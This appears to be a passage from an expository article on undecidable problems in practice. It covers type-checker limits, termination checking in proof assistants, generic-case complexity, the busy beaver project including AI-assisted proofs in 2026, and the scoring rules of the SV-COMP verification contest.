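Grigore first concluded that all Java type checkers have bugs. *Why does a Turing-complete type system make type checking undecidable?* (2017) reports that the later version of the article corrected this. A Java type checker can be right whenever it gives an answer, but it will then never finish on some programs.

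The standard Java compiler, javac, can crash when a subtype search goes too deep. Ordinary programs are very unlikely to contain Grigore's constructions. Even for a small hand-designed machine, the Java code took up several megabytes, and javac needed minutes to process inputs of up to ten letters. The designers of C# and Scala ruled out the construction by forbidding declarations that let types grow without limit, though Scala's type checking is undecidable for other reasons.

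### Haskell and Rust

Haskell programmers write rules called instance declarations, which are much like the two rules about printing. *Instance declarations and resolution*, part of the manual for GHC, the main Haskell compiler, describes restrictions that make the search terminate. Each condition of a rule must contain fewer type names and variables than the conclusion, and no variable may occur more often in a condition than in the conclusion. The size of the type is then a ranking function. The rule "if T is printable, then T is printable" breaks the first restriction because its condition is no smaller than its conclusion.

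The test also rejects harmless rules, so programmers can switch it off with the UndecidableInstances option. Keith Wansbrough showed in 1998 that instance declarations can then simulate a Turing machine. GHC still stops with an error after 200 nested steps, unless the programmer changes the limit.

Rust's traits work similarly. *Typing is Hard*, an online survey of type systems, cites an interpreter written entirely with traits for a tiny programming language. The compiler runs programs in this interpreter by checking types. It stops after 128 nested steps by default, and programmers can raise this limit too.

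### A word problem in Swift

A Swift protocol lists what a type must provide, which can include other types. Suppose a protocol requires two types, A and B, that must also satisfy the protocol. If T satisfies it, then so do T.A, T.A.B, T.B.B.A and so on, with one name for every word made from the letters A and B. The protocol can also contain equations such as A.B == B.A. To find out whether two names refer to the same type, the compiler has to solve a word problem in which the letters have no inverses.

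Slava Pestov, who works on the Swift compiler, gave a protocol with five letters and seven equations in *Swift type checking is undecidable* (2020). No algorithm can solve this problem for that protocol. The compiler's method at the time gave an answer for every protocol, so it had to be wrong for some. The method had already caused crashes and incorrectly compiled programs.

Pestov replaced it with Knuth–Bendix completion, which runs until it succeeds or reaches a limit on the number or length of its rules. If it succeeds, the compiler can decide every equality in the protocol. If it reaches a limit, the compiler rejects the protocol with an error.

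Completion can run forever even on an easy word problem, such as the one for bab = aba, so the compiler also rejects some harmless protocols. One has the single equation X.Y == X.Y.X. Here too, introducing a new name, W, for X.Y lets completion finish. In *The "Requirement Machine", a new generics implementation based on term rewriting*, Pestov reports only one real project that ran into the limits of completion, the database library RealmSwift. Its developers could fix this by adding an equation that they had wanted anyway but that the old compiler had not handled. This is Pestov's own experience rather than a systematic count, but it suggests that the new limits cause users little trouble.

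Pestov later found a second way to encode computation in Swift, which the new method does not cover. *Termination checking for type substitution* represents a string of letters as nested types and makes the compiler apply these rules to it:

- If the first letter is a, add bc at the end.
- If it is b, add a at the end.
- If it is c, add aaa at the end.
- After each addition, delete the first two letters.

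The compiler rewrites aaa to abc, then to cbc, caaa and aaaaa. The number of a's goes from 3 to 5, which combines two steps of the Collatz loop, from 3 to 10 and from 10 to 5. The compiler stops when only one a remains. Similar rules can simulate any Turing machine. According to *Two more undecidable problems in the Swift type system*, a universal machine, which can run any program, takes 578 types.

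Pestov saw no strong reason to guarantee that this process terminates, because that would mean rejecting some valid programs. But users occasionally write an endless loop by accident, and the compiler then hangs or crashes. In Pestov's example, working out the type `G<X>.A` leads to `X.A.A`, which leads back to `G<X>.A`. With a check for repeated types or a limit on the number of steps, the compiler would report an ordinary error instead.

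### What limits can and cannot do

Most of these compilers stop after a fixed number of nested steps:

| Compiler or standard | Default limit |
|---|---|
| C++ standard | At least 1,024 levels recommended |
| GCC, for C++ | 900 levels |
| GHC, for Haskell | 200 levels |
| Rust | 128 levels |
| TypeScript in 2021 | 50 levels, or 5 million generated types |

When the limit stops the search, the program may be wrong, or it may be correct and need a higher limit. A contributor to the Haskell mailing list thread *Undecidable Instances* made this point and added that, in practice, GHC's record of the steps usually makes it easy to tell which.

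Some useful code does reach these limits. In TypeScript, a conditional type depends on a test of another type and can refer to itself. The TypeScript 4.5 release notes give the example of a type that removes spaces from the start of a string, one per step, and used to fail when there were 50 of them. Each step passes its result directly to the next, so the compiler doesn't need to store the earlier steps. Version 4.5 therefore introduced a much higher limit for types of this form.

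The bug report *Context reduction stack overflow without undecidable instances* describes a similar problem in Haskell. Arithmetic on types was certain to terminate and had passed GHC's termination test, but GHC still stopped at its depth limit when the numbers were large. Undecidability did not cause this failure, and a higher limit would have let the computation finish.

A depth limit also doesn't prevent long compile times. *C++ templates are turing complete* (2005) reproduces a short program by Veldhuizen that took over 24 hours to compile. Each type needs five new types, for 16 levels, so the compiler has to generate 5^16 types, or about 153 billion, at the last level alone. Sixteen levels is far below a limit of 1,024. In *Compiler hangs*, a GHC user describes a few lines of Haskell that used 32 gigabytes of memory without triggering the depth limit.

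Sometimes a compiler fails because of a change in the compiler itself. According to the bug report *5.1 regression from 5.0*, TypeScript 5.1 could run out of memory on a file that only imported the popular library lodash. Developers traced the problem to a single change made since version 5.0.

TypeScript's developers have also given up correctness in some cases. In *Has anyone seen a language with sub-typing and recursive parametric type aliases?*, Gariano (2020) examined the compiler's code and found that the compiler answered "yes" to a subtype question once the same named type had come up five times. This keeps the search short, but the compiler may accept a program that it should reject.

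Others have deliberately used the type system as a computer. Lightrun's *TypeScripts Type System is Turing Complete*, a copy of a GitHub discussion, includes a test for prime numbers written only in types. Dimitri Mitropoulos ran the video game Doom in TypeScript's types. According to Software Engineering Daily's *SED1851 Doom TypeScript* (2025), the project took a year and used 3.5 trillion lines of types and 90 gigabytes of memory.

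### Proof assistants require termination

Agda, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, programs that help people write and check proofs. They are also programming languages, in which a proof is a program whose type is the statement it proves. Unlike C++, they normally require a recursive function to come with evidence that it terminates.

Without the requirement that functions terminate, users could prove false statements. Suppose Lean accepted the definition f(n) = f(n) + 1 for a function on whole numbers. Evaluating f would never finish, and subtracting f(n) from both sides would prove that 0 = 1.

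The simplest evidence is structural. Each recursive call must receive a part of the original argument, such as n when the argument is n + 1, or the rest of a list after its first element. This function passes the check:

    sum(0) = 0
    sum(n + 1) = (n + 1) + sum(n)

The next function counts how often a number can be halved, rounding down, before it reaches 0:

    halvings(0) = 0
    halvings(n + 1) = 1 + halvings((n + 1) / 2)

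A function that handles n + 1 by calling itself on (n + 1)/2 always terminates, since halving a positive whole number makes it smaller. But the structural check rejects it because (n + 1)/2 is the result of a calculation, not a part of n + 1. Agda's check also combines information from several calls, much like the size-change method, so it accepts Ackermann's function as usually written. Rocq's basic check needs one argument that shrinks in every call, so users have to rewrite Ackermann's function as two nested functions.

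Users have several ways round a rejection:

- They can name a quantity that falls and prove that it does. For `halvings`, they would prove that (n + 1)/2 is less than n + 1. Lean can often find such simple proofs automatically.
- They can add a second argument, known as fuel, that falls by 1 with each call. The function returns a default value when the fuel runs out. Starting `halvings` with n units of fuel is always enough for the number n.
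- They can switch off the check. In Lean, a function marked "partial" can run, but proofs cannot use its definition. Agda lets users simply declare that a function terminates, and a false declaration can make false statements provable.

To prove that a function counting Collatz steps terminates for every starting number, you would have to prove the Collatz conjecture. Lean accepts the function without that proof if it has a step limit, called fuel, and gives up after, say, a thousand steps.

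Termination doesn't guarantee that a check finishes in a reasonable time. Ackermann's function passes, but its value for the arguments 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, and a computer that followed the definition step by step would never finish in practice. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that type checking in Lean is also undecidable, because a program can assume without proof that some quantity cannot fall forever. Like the compilers above, Lean has default limits on depth and total work, and reports an error when a check exceeds them.

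## Are the hard instances rare?

There are two common explanations for why tools settle so many instances of undecidable problems. One is that hard instances are rare, so an algorithm would almost always succeed on a random program. The other is that real programs are far from random, because people write them for a purpose, usually know why their loops end, and change the code if a tool cannot analyze it.

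### Easy on almost all inputs

Group theorists noticed in the 1990s that simple strategies often worked on undecidable problems. *Generic-case complexity, decision problems in group theory and random walks* (Kapovich, Myasnikov and colleagues, 2002) defined generic-case complexity to explain this. A set of inputs is generic if its share of all inputs up to length n approaches 100% as n grows. An algorithm solves a problem generically in linear time if it never gives a wrong answer and, on some generic set, answers within a time proportional to the input's length. It may run forever on all other inputs, so even an undecidable problem can be solved generically in linear time.

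The word problem for Boone's groups is undecidable, but counting one generator settles it for almost all long words. Every relation contains the generator k as often as its inverse, so applying relations never changes the difference between the two counts. If the counts differ, the word cannot equal 1, and in a long random word they rarely agree. However, each word that encodes the halting problem equals 1 exactly when k commutes with a certain other word. These words contain k and its inverse once each, so the test settles none of them.

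Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Report on Generic Case Complexity*, give a similar example. The input to the Post correspondence problem is a list of pairs of words, such as (a, ab) and (ba, a). The question is whether some sequence of pairs gives the same text when we join the first words as when we join the second words. Here, taking the two pairs in order works, since a + ba and ab + a are both aba. The problem is undecidable, but any solution must start with a pair in which one word begins with the other. Among 20 random pairs of words with up to 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet, the chance of finding any such pair is at most about 1 in 2,500. An algorithm can therefore answer "no" almost every time after checking only for such a pair.

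### Machines that fall off the tape

The best-known result of this kind concerns halting itself. Hamkins and Miasnikov, in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, consider Turing machines with n states, plus a halting state, and a tape that has a left end but no right end. If the machine's head moves left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends without reaching the halting state. The following algorithm decides halting for a share of these machines that approaches 100% as n grows:

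1. Run the machine until it halts, falls off the tape or returns to a state it has been in before. This takes at most n steps.
2. If it halted, answer "yes". If it fell off, answer "no". Otherwise, give no answer.

The algorithm succeeds because most of these machines fall off the tape early. A random machine with many states almost always enters a new state on each of its first steps. Its instruction for a new state is as likely to move the head left as right, so the head moves at random at first. Half of all machines fall off on the first step. A head that keeps moving at random falls off within 100 steps in 92% of cases, and eventually falls off with probability 1.

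The share of failures shrinks slowly. The same calculation shows that the algorithm gives no answer for about 22% of machines with 100 states, and that this drops below 1% only at tens of millions of states. Alexander Rybalov proved in 2007 that no algorithm that avoids wrong answers can make its failures vanish exponentially fast. One can see why by adding useless states to a machine:

1. Take any machine M with m states and add states that it never enters. The larger machine behaves exactly like M.
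2. Among machines with n states, at least 1 in (4(n + 1))^(2m) is such a copy of M. This share shrinks as n grows, but more slowly than exponentially.
3. If the algorithm's failures vanished exponentially fast, it would therefore answer for at least one copy once n was large enough.
4. Trying it on larger and larger copies would then decide whether M halts, for every M, which is impossible.

The proof by Hamkins and Miasnikov doesn't work if the tape is endless in both directions, because the head can't fall off. They could decide only about 13.5% of the machines with such a tape, the ones with no instruction that leads to the halting state.

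### How the answer depends on counting

Other ways of counting programs give different answers:

| What we count | Can an algorithm settle almost all cases? |
|---|---|
| Turing machines whose tape has a left end | Yes |
| Turing machines whose tape is endless both ways | Open in 2015 |
| "Normalised" Turing machines, with either tape | No |
| All strings of the eight characters used in BF | Yes |
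| Valid BF programs | No |

Rybalov (2017), in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, proves that the halting problem is generically undecidable for normalised machines, in which instructions near the start of the program cannot lead to states with high numbers. Every Turing machine has an equivalent normalised one, so the restriction excludes no computation. Without the restriction, the problem is generically decidable for machines whose tape has a left end.

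Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, uses an invented version of C++ to show how easily a language can be designed to make hard instances rare. In this language, SpaciousC++, a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Programmers could still write any C++ program in it by adding spaces, but almost every SpaciousC++ program would halt at once. Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result" and regards machines that fall off the tape as another example.

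BF is a programming language with eight one-character commands, two of which are brackets that mark loops. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler show in *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems* that the brackets don't match in almost all long strings of these characters. If we count such a string as a program that never halts, checking the brackets is enough to decide halting for almost all long strings.

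Among valid programs, however, the share on which a supposed decider D fails never falls below some fixed positive level as programs get longer. BF skips a loop if the current memory cell contains 0, as every cell does at the start, so putting any loop in front of a program doesn't change what it does. For a program of 10 characters, copies made this way account for at least 1 in 69 billion valid programs of every length from 12 upwards. The program Q from the diagonal argument, which does the opposite of what D predicts, also has such copies. Each copy, run on its own text, does the opposite of what D predicts for it, so D fails on all of them.

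That level may be extremely low. If Q has 1,000 characters, this argument guarantees only 1 failure in about 10^905 programs. Köhler and colleagues also prove that one positive level holds for every algorithm, though only at infinitely many program lengths rather than all. Neither result shows that failures are common.

Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, prove a similar result for every "optimal" language, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. Their argument uses H, the number of programs of up to n bits that halt:

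1. Anyone who knows n and H can run all these programs in parallel until H of them have halted. The rest never will.
2. It is then easy to construct a string that none of them outputs. By definition, no program of up to n bits produces this string.
3. If H had a description much shorter than n bits, a short program could contain that description and produce the string. So H has no such description.
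4. An algorithm that failed on only 1 in 2^d programs would give an estimate of H, and about n − d bits would be enough to correct it. That would be a short description of H if d were large, so d cannot grow without limit.

It is unclear whether C++ behaves like valid BF, because Valmari could not determine whether the copies of a C++ program keep a fixed share as length grows. These theorems concern programs that crash at once or consist mostly of code that never runs, so they have little bearing on software that people use. Random group presentations are a better example of rare hard cases, because Dehn's algorithm solves the word problem for most of them.

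For some undecidable problems, the hard inputs are not rare. *Generic complexity of undecidable problems* (Myasnikov and Rybalov, 2008) shows that some semigroups have word problems that are undecidable on every generic set, meaning every set that contains almost all inputs. *Generic undecidability of existential theory of integer numbers ring* (Rybalov, 2016) proves the same for the problem of deciding whether integers with given arithmetical properties exist, which includes the question of whether a Diophantine equation has integer solutions.

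### Do most programs stop quickly or never?

Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, consider running times as well as programs, and assume that the times follow some computable probability distribution. Any such distribution gives very long times little probability, so one can calculate a time after which a program that is still running has less than, say, a one-in-a-million chance of ever halting. But the assumed distribution may have nothing to do with how long programs actually run, in which case the calculated chance is unreliable.

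A second result of theirs doesn't need this assumption. A program that halts also describes its own running time, because one can run it and count the steps. A program of N bits can therefore stop only at times describable in roughly N bits, and most very large numbers have no description that short. After about 2^(2N) steps, the times at which the program could still stop become increasingly sparse. But the program could halt at any one of those times, so their sparseness doesn't show that it will probably run forever.

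### Programs with a reason to stop

A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to expect it to end. The loop may go through a list, count down to zero or halve its search range. Each of these reasons corresponds to a simple ranking function that a termination prover can look for. Vardi's suggestion that programmers hardly ever think of deep reasons fits this account, though no measurements support it either.

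Programmers also adapt their code to their tools. For example, eBPF lets developers run their own programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An endless loop or a faulty memory access there could bring down the whole computer, so the kernel runs a program only after a verifier has accepted it.

According to *SafeBPF* (2024), the verifier makes two passes. The first rejects programs with unbounded loops, instructions that can never run, or jumps outside the program. It also rejects programs longer than 4,096 instructions, or a million for privileged users. The second pass simulates the program and tracks the kind of value in each register (a small storage slot in the processor). For example, if a program adds two memory addresses, the verifier treats the result as an ordinary number and rejects any later attempt to use it as an address.

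These restrictions make the verifier's task decidable, but the task can still be too large. A program with 20 independent branches in a row has over a million possible paths. The verifier skips paths that appear redundant and rejects the program if the simulation becomes too complex. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) points out that the verifier also cannot be too cautious, or it would reject too many safe programs.

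The eBPF verifier does reject some safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects made in response to such rejections. In 27 of them, the developers split or simplified a large program to stay within the verifier's limits. The developers of one program, BMC, had to split it into seven. In another 22 changes, developers rewrote their source code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could analyze.

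It can be hard to tell what to change in a rejected program. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections, 47% of which returned only a general code for invalid input. The same error message could have up to nine different causes. The verifier reports where it stopped, but the mistake may be much earlier, where it lost information it needed. Zheng and colleagues built a tool, bpfix, that uses the log to find this earlier point.

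Every eBPF program in normal use has passed the verifier, often after changes like these. A high success rate on such programs would therefore partly measure the developers' work. The same is true of Z3's near-perfect score on queries from projects that people had already verified with Z3.

### Attackers and open conjectures

An attacker wants the tool to fail and can study it before writing a program. A flaw that affects only one program in a trillion still matters if the attacker can find that program. *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023) counts 56 published eBPF vulnerabilities between 2010 and 2023, most of them in the verifier. The verifier grew from 7,306 lines of code in March 2019 to 17,904 in April 2023, partly to fix such vulnerabilities.

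These vulnerabilities came from mistakes that made the verifier accept unsafe programs, not from undecidability. A sound verifier can reject any program it cannot analyse, so a hard program alone doesn't help an attacker. The Linux community has largely decided against letting unprivileged users load eBPF programs. The 2023 proposal would add runtime checks to block faulty memory accesses that the verifier missed.

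Mathematicians also choose questions that are harder than typical ones. They work on an open conjecture because the easy methods have failed, and nobody knows a reason why the corresponding program should halt or run forever. Calude and Stay cite a program of 3,484 bits that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Their result about sparse stopping times would apply to this program only after it had run for a number of steps with about 2,100 digits.

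Treating the program for Goldbach's conjecture as a random one also doesn't give the conjecture a meaningful probability. Calude and Stay point out that one could design a programming language in which a single bit stands for the whole program. The time limit would then be tiny, but the conjecture would be no easier to settle.

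## What happens when every small program is examined?

Results about random programs depend on how one counts the programs. Researchers can avoid this problem by examining every program of a fixed size. Since the 1960s they have done this for Turing machines with a few states that start on an endless tape of zeros. For each state and each symbol it might read (0 or 1), a machine has at most one instruction, which specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If the machine has no instruction for its current state and symbol, it halts.

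### The busy beaver function

In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced S(n), the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

No program can compute S(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n. Suppose a program gave, for each n, a number f(n) at least as large as S(n). To find out whether an n-state machine halts, we could run it for f(n) steps. If it were still running, it would have outlasted every n-state machine that halts, so it would never halt. This would decide the halting problem, because a machine can begin by writing any input on its blank tape.

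A single value such as S(5) concerns only finitely many machines, so the argument doesn't rule out finding it. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. But Aaronson points out in *Busy Beaver Updates* that such a record could be the right value without anyone knowing it. Confirming it requires a proof that every machine still running after that many steps will run forever. Allen Brady, who had proved that S(4) = 107, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the corresponding result for five states.

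Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) prove in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that S(5) = 47,176,870. They collaborated through bbchallenge, an online project that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most contributors had no academic position, and some were anonymous.

### From 17 trillion machines to 181 million

There are 16,679,880,978,201 ways to fill in the instructions of a five-state machine, but most of the differences between them don't matter. The proof therefore starts with a machine that has no instructions, and adds one only when the machine reaches a step that has no instruction. For example, if the first instruction is "write 0, move right and stay in the same state", the machine moves right forever and never uses the other nine instructions, so this one case covers about 794 billion machines.

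The proof also numbers the states in the order in which the machine first enters them, so it doesn't examine the same machine again with its states renamed. It leaves out mirror images too. This reduces the list to 181,385,789 machines.

Each machine then goes through a series of deciders. In this project, a decider is a program that always stops and returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". The table gives the series in slightly simplified order:

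| Method | Halt | Never halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Loop detection | 48,379,711 | 126,994,099 |
| 2. n-gram closed position set | 0 | 6,005,142 |
| 3. Repeated word list | 0 | 6,577 |
| 4. Finite automata | 0 | 23 |
| 5. Weighted finite automata | 0 | 17 |
| 6. Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 0 |
| 7. Individual proofs | 0 | 13 |
| 8. Reduction to a machine already settled | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 48,379,894 | 133,005,895 |

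The loop detector looks for a series of states and symbols that occurs twice in a row. If the head (the part that reads and writes) starts both rounds in the same place, the machine will repeat the round forever. It will also run forever if the head starts each round at the furthest point it has reached on one side of the tape, because only zeros lie ahead and the machine repeats its pattern further along. Running each machine for 130 steps settles 97% of the list.

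### A decider at work

The second decider can handle machines that never repeat themselves. This three-state machine is an example:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, enter B | Write 1, move left, stay in A |
| B | Write 1, move left, enter C | Write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | Halt | Write 1, move left, enter A |

The machine builds a block of 1s and sweeps back and forth across it, adding a 1 at each end. The sweeps keep getting longer, so the loop detector finds no loop. The machine would halt if it ever read a 0 in state C.

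The decider tracks only the cell under the head and its two neighbours. We can write this window as 0[1]1, with the head's cell in brackets.

1. The machine starts in state A with the window 0[0]0. It writes 1 and moves right. The cell that comes into view is still blank, so the machine is in state B with 1[0]0.
2. It writes 1 and moves left, which leads to state C with 0[1]1.
3. It moves left again, which leads to state A with 0[0]1. A 1 has now dropped out of the window on the right. The decider doesn't remember where that 1 is, so from now on it allows either symbol whenever a new cell comes into view on the right.
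4. The machine writes 1 and moves right into state B. The new cell could contain either symbol, so the decider adds both 1[1]0 and 1[1]1.
5. The decider treats the left side in the same way and continues until it finds no new windows. It also returns to earlier windows to add any possibilities it has since allowed.

It ends with 11 combinations:

| State | Possible windows |
|---|---|
| A | 0[0]0, 0[0]1, 1[0]1, 0[1]1, 1[1]1 |
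| B | 1[0]0, 1[0]1, 1[1]0, 1[1]1 |
| C | 0[1]1, 1[1]1 |

In state C the machine always reads a 1, so it never halts. This method is a form of abstract interpretation. The list includes windows that never occur, such as 1[0]1, which would require a gap between 1s that the real tape never has. If such a window led to a halt, the decider would have to return "unknown". Wider windows rule out more of these false possibilities. For about 887,000 of the five-state machines, the decider also had to record which states the machine was in when it recently visited each cell.

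The third decider treats a pattern repeated several times in a row as if it could repeat any larger number of times. The fourth and fifth describe the possible tapes with finite automata. The weighted automata can also add up numbers, so they can express facts such as "there are as many 0s as 1s". Contributors found some of these 40 automata through searches that took weeks, but the final proof only has to check them.

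### The last 13 machines

Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. Five of them store three numbers on the tape and would halt if a linear relation between the numbers ever failed. Another five run two binary counters and would halt if a counter overflowed at the wrong moment.

The other three are named after Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, whose 2003 program left 43 five-state machines unsettled. Skelet #1 starts to loop only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps, and each pass through the loop takes 8,468,569,863 steps. Skelet #10 runs two counters that represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers, and it would halt if the counters ever fell out of sync. Skelet #17, the last to be settled, repeatedly changes a list of whole numbers and would halt if the first two were 0 and all the others were even. The proof that it never halts is almost 7,000 lines of Rocq.

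An anonymous contributor called mxdys released the complete Rocq proof in spring 2024. Rocq checks a proof that each decider is correct, then generates the list of machines itself and runs the deciders on them. This takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Rocq needs to read only the 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions.

The same code confirms that S(4) = 107. In the original 1983 proof, Brady examined printouts of the remaining machines and was satisfied that none would ever stop.

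### Six states

The same listing method gives about 33 billion six-state machines. Some of these halt, but only after far too many steps to simulate. According to *BB(6)*, a page on the project's BusyBeaverWiki, mxdys found the current record holder in June 2025. To describe its running time, let *a* be a tower of eight 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on), and let *b* be a tower of *a* 10s. The machine halts after more steps than a tower of *b* 10s.

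Researchers can show that such a machine halts by proving rules that each cover a huge number of steps. For an earlier record holder, the program applying the rules needed only each huge number's remainder when divided by 3, which it could compute without writing the number out.

Machines that nobody has yet shown to halt or to run forever are called holdouts. BusyBeaverWiki has lists of them going back to 2023, but the lists count differently. Two machines are equivalent if settling one also settles the other. The first lists apparently count equivalent machines separately, while those since June 2024 remove known equivalents:

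| Date | Equivalents counted separately | Equivalents counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | 1,458,704 | – |
| 27 May 2023 | 181,851 | – |
| 13 May 2024 | 35,788 | – |
| 29 January 2026 | – | 1,314 |
| 31 August 2026 | – | 999 |
| 30 October 2026 | 1,303 | 608 |

So the count has fallen from 1,458,704 in May 2023 to 1,303, not to 608. The figure of 1,303 is about one in every 25 million machines on the full list. The wiki also gives an "informal" count of 998 without explaining it. That count probably leaves out machines whose proofs nobody has yet checked in Rocq, but counts equivalent machines separately.

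The pace has increased. The number of unsettled machines, counting equivalent ones once, fell by 315 in the seven months to the end of August 2026 and by 391 in the following two months. The earlier figure includes a drop of 57 in April, which came mostly from contributors finding new equivalences rather than settling machines.

Better methods have helped more than longer runs. In 2025 one contributor ran an existing program with unusually high limits on 2,728 holdouts and settled 11. Later that year, mxdys ran a new version of the finite-automaton method on 1,534 holdouts and settled 113 on the first attempt.

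Proofs about some machines have used results from other areas of mathematics. The first proof for one six-state machine relied on the Baker–Wüstholz theorem, which belongs to the same theory as Baker's limits on the solutions of y² = x³ + k. Contributors have since found a proof that doesn't use the theorem.

### What AI contributed in 2026

BusyBeaverWiki's *This Month in Beaver Research* (*TMBR*, 2026) for September cites the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor in that month's results. The number of six-state holdouts fell from 999 to 797 during the month.

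BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for August reports that mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 six-state machines, 16 of which belonged to a single family. Reviewers had confirmed only two of the proofs when the report appeared, but mxdys had settled the whole family by 4 September. The model also wrote 32 other Rocq proofs and helped find previously untried settings that let existing deciders settle ten more machines.

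People also solved machines by other means. For example, a contributor called prurq showed that four holdouts halt by simulating them to the end.

AI also helped check the five-state result a second time. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for July, Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's model Claude to translate the proof into Lean. By 14 July the translation lacked only Skelet #1 and Skelet #17, and it was complete on 25 July.

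Claude also helped to find a value of a related function, the "beeping busy beaver" BBB(n), which is the largest number of steps after which an n-state machine can use one of its states for the last time. The machine may keep running forever in its other states. This is harder to establish than halting, because no simulation can show that a machine will never return to a state. In 2021 Nick Drozd found a four-state machine that uses one of its states for the last time after 32,779,478 steps. A list from June 2025 still contained 3,713 holdouts for this problem. On 2 August 2026 a contributor called carrino, working with Claude, completed a Rocq proof that no four-state machine takes longer than Drozd's.

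There was similar progress on other kinds of small program. In September and October contributors used GPT-6 and the AI prover Aristotle to write Lean proofs for 22 holdouts with two states and five symbols. By 3 November mxdys had confirmed all 22 in Rocq, which left 37 holdouts. In March Claude Opus 4.6 settled the last 140 programs of size 21 in Fractran. A Fractran program is a list of fractions. It repeatedly multiplies a whole number by the first fraction in the list that gives another whole number, and halts when none does.

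### Antihydra

Determining S(n) for larger n means solving famous problems. A 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and some machines with a few hundred states halt only if the standard axioms of set theory are contradictory. People designed those machines, but in June 2024 contributors working through the six-state holdouts found a machine that already poses a very hard problem, and they named it Antihydra.

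BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reduces its behaviour to a few lines:

    h := 8
    c := 0
    while c ≠ −1:
        if h is even: c := c + 2
        else: c := c − 1
        h := h + h/2, rounded down

| Rounds done | h | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 |
| 5 | 60 | 7 |
| 6 | 90 | 9 |

Antihydra halts if, at some point, h has been odd more than twice as often as even. As in the Collatz loop, each step depends on whether a number is even, and nobody knows how to predict the long-run pattern of even and odd values.

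If h were even or odd at random, like the toss of a coin, c would rise by half a unit per round on average. We can then calculate the chance that the machine ever halts:

1. Let q be the chance that c ever falls to one less than its present value. Half the time this happens at once. Otherwise c rises by 2 and then has to fall by 3 in total, which has probability q³. So q = 1/2 + q³/2.
2. The possible solutions are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Because c tends to rise, the smaller one is correct.
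3. From a value of c, the counter has to fall by c + 1 to reach −1. The chance of this is 0.618 to the power c + 1.

At the start, with c = 0, the chance that c ever falls to −1 is 62%. The case that Antihydra never halts therefore depends on the 2^38 (about 275 billion) rounds that contributors have computed, after which c is above 137 billion. From there, this chance is below 10^−28,723,042,565.

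This is not a proof, because the values of h are fixed and only look random. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict that a machine will certainly halt when it provably never does. To prove that Antihydra runs forever, one would have to show that odd values of h never make up more than two-thirds of the total. After n rounds, h − 1 equals K × (3/2)^n rounded down, where K is a constant. Mahler's Z-number problem is a similar question about such sequences and has been open for decades. Antihydra was still unsolved in late October 2026.

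### Other Collatz-like machines

Contributors call machines like Antihydra "Cryptids". BusyBeaverWiki lists nine six-state Cryptids that probably never halt, and others that probably halt. One more has an estimated 2 in 5 chance of halting. At the start of November 2026, nobody had proved whether any of them halts.

One of the nine, Space Needle, generates larger and larger numbers and halts if it reaches a power of 2. In September a contributor called Seiji extended the computation to 100 million numbers, the last of which has over 94 million binary digits. None was a power of 2, and none was divisible by 2 more than 25 times.

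Other holdouts lead to puzzles with no known link to a famous problem. One puzzle starts with the pair a = 1 and b = 2. If a is at least b, the next pair is a − b and 4b + 2. Otherwise it is 2a + 1 and b − a. The machine halts if the two numbers are ever equal. The first pairs are (1, 2), (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4) and (1, 18). The contributors made this the first problem of their "Beaver Math Olympiad", and it is still open. mxdys added the ninth problem on 1 August 2026, and its machine was among those settled by 24 September.

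## How much do the tools still leave unsolved?

The busy beaver project can list the machines it has not settled. Nobody has such a list for ordinary software, but researchers compare tools on the same problems in yearly contests. The largest is SV-COMP, the Competition on Software Verification, whose organisers ran 74 tools in 2026, mostly on 36,402 tasks about C programs and 1,731 about Java programs.

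### How SV-COMP works

Each task consists of a program, a property and the verdict that a correct tool should reach. The property might be that the program always stops, or that it never reaches a marked error. A tool may use 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, give the scoring rules:

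| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct proof that the property holds | +2 |
| Correct report of an error | +1 |
| No answer | 0 |
| False alarm | −16 |
| Wrong proof | −32 |

Guessing raises a tool's score on average only if more than 16 in 17 of its guesses are right, so giving no answer is usually better in doubtful cases.

For many tasks, the tool must also supply a witness. If it reports an error, the witness describes a run that leads to the error. If it reports a proof, the witness typically contains loop invariants. A separate program, called a validator, must confirm the witness before the tool gets any points.

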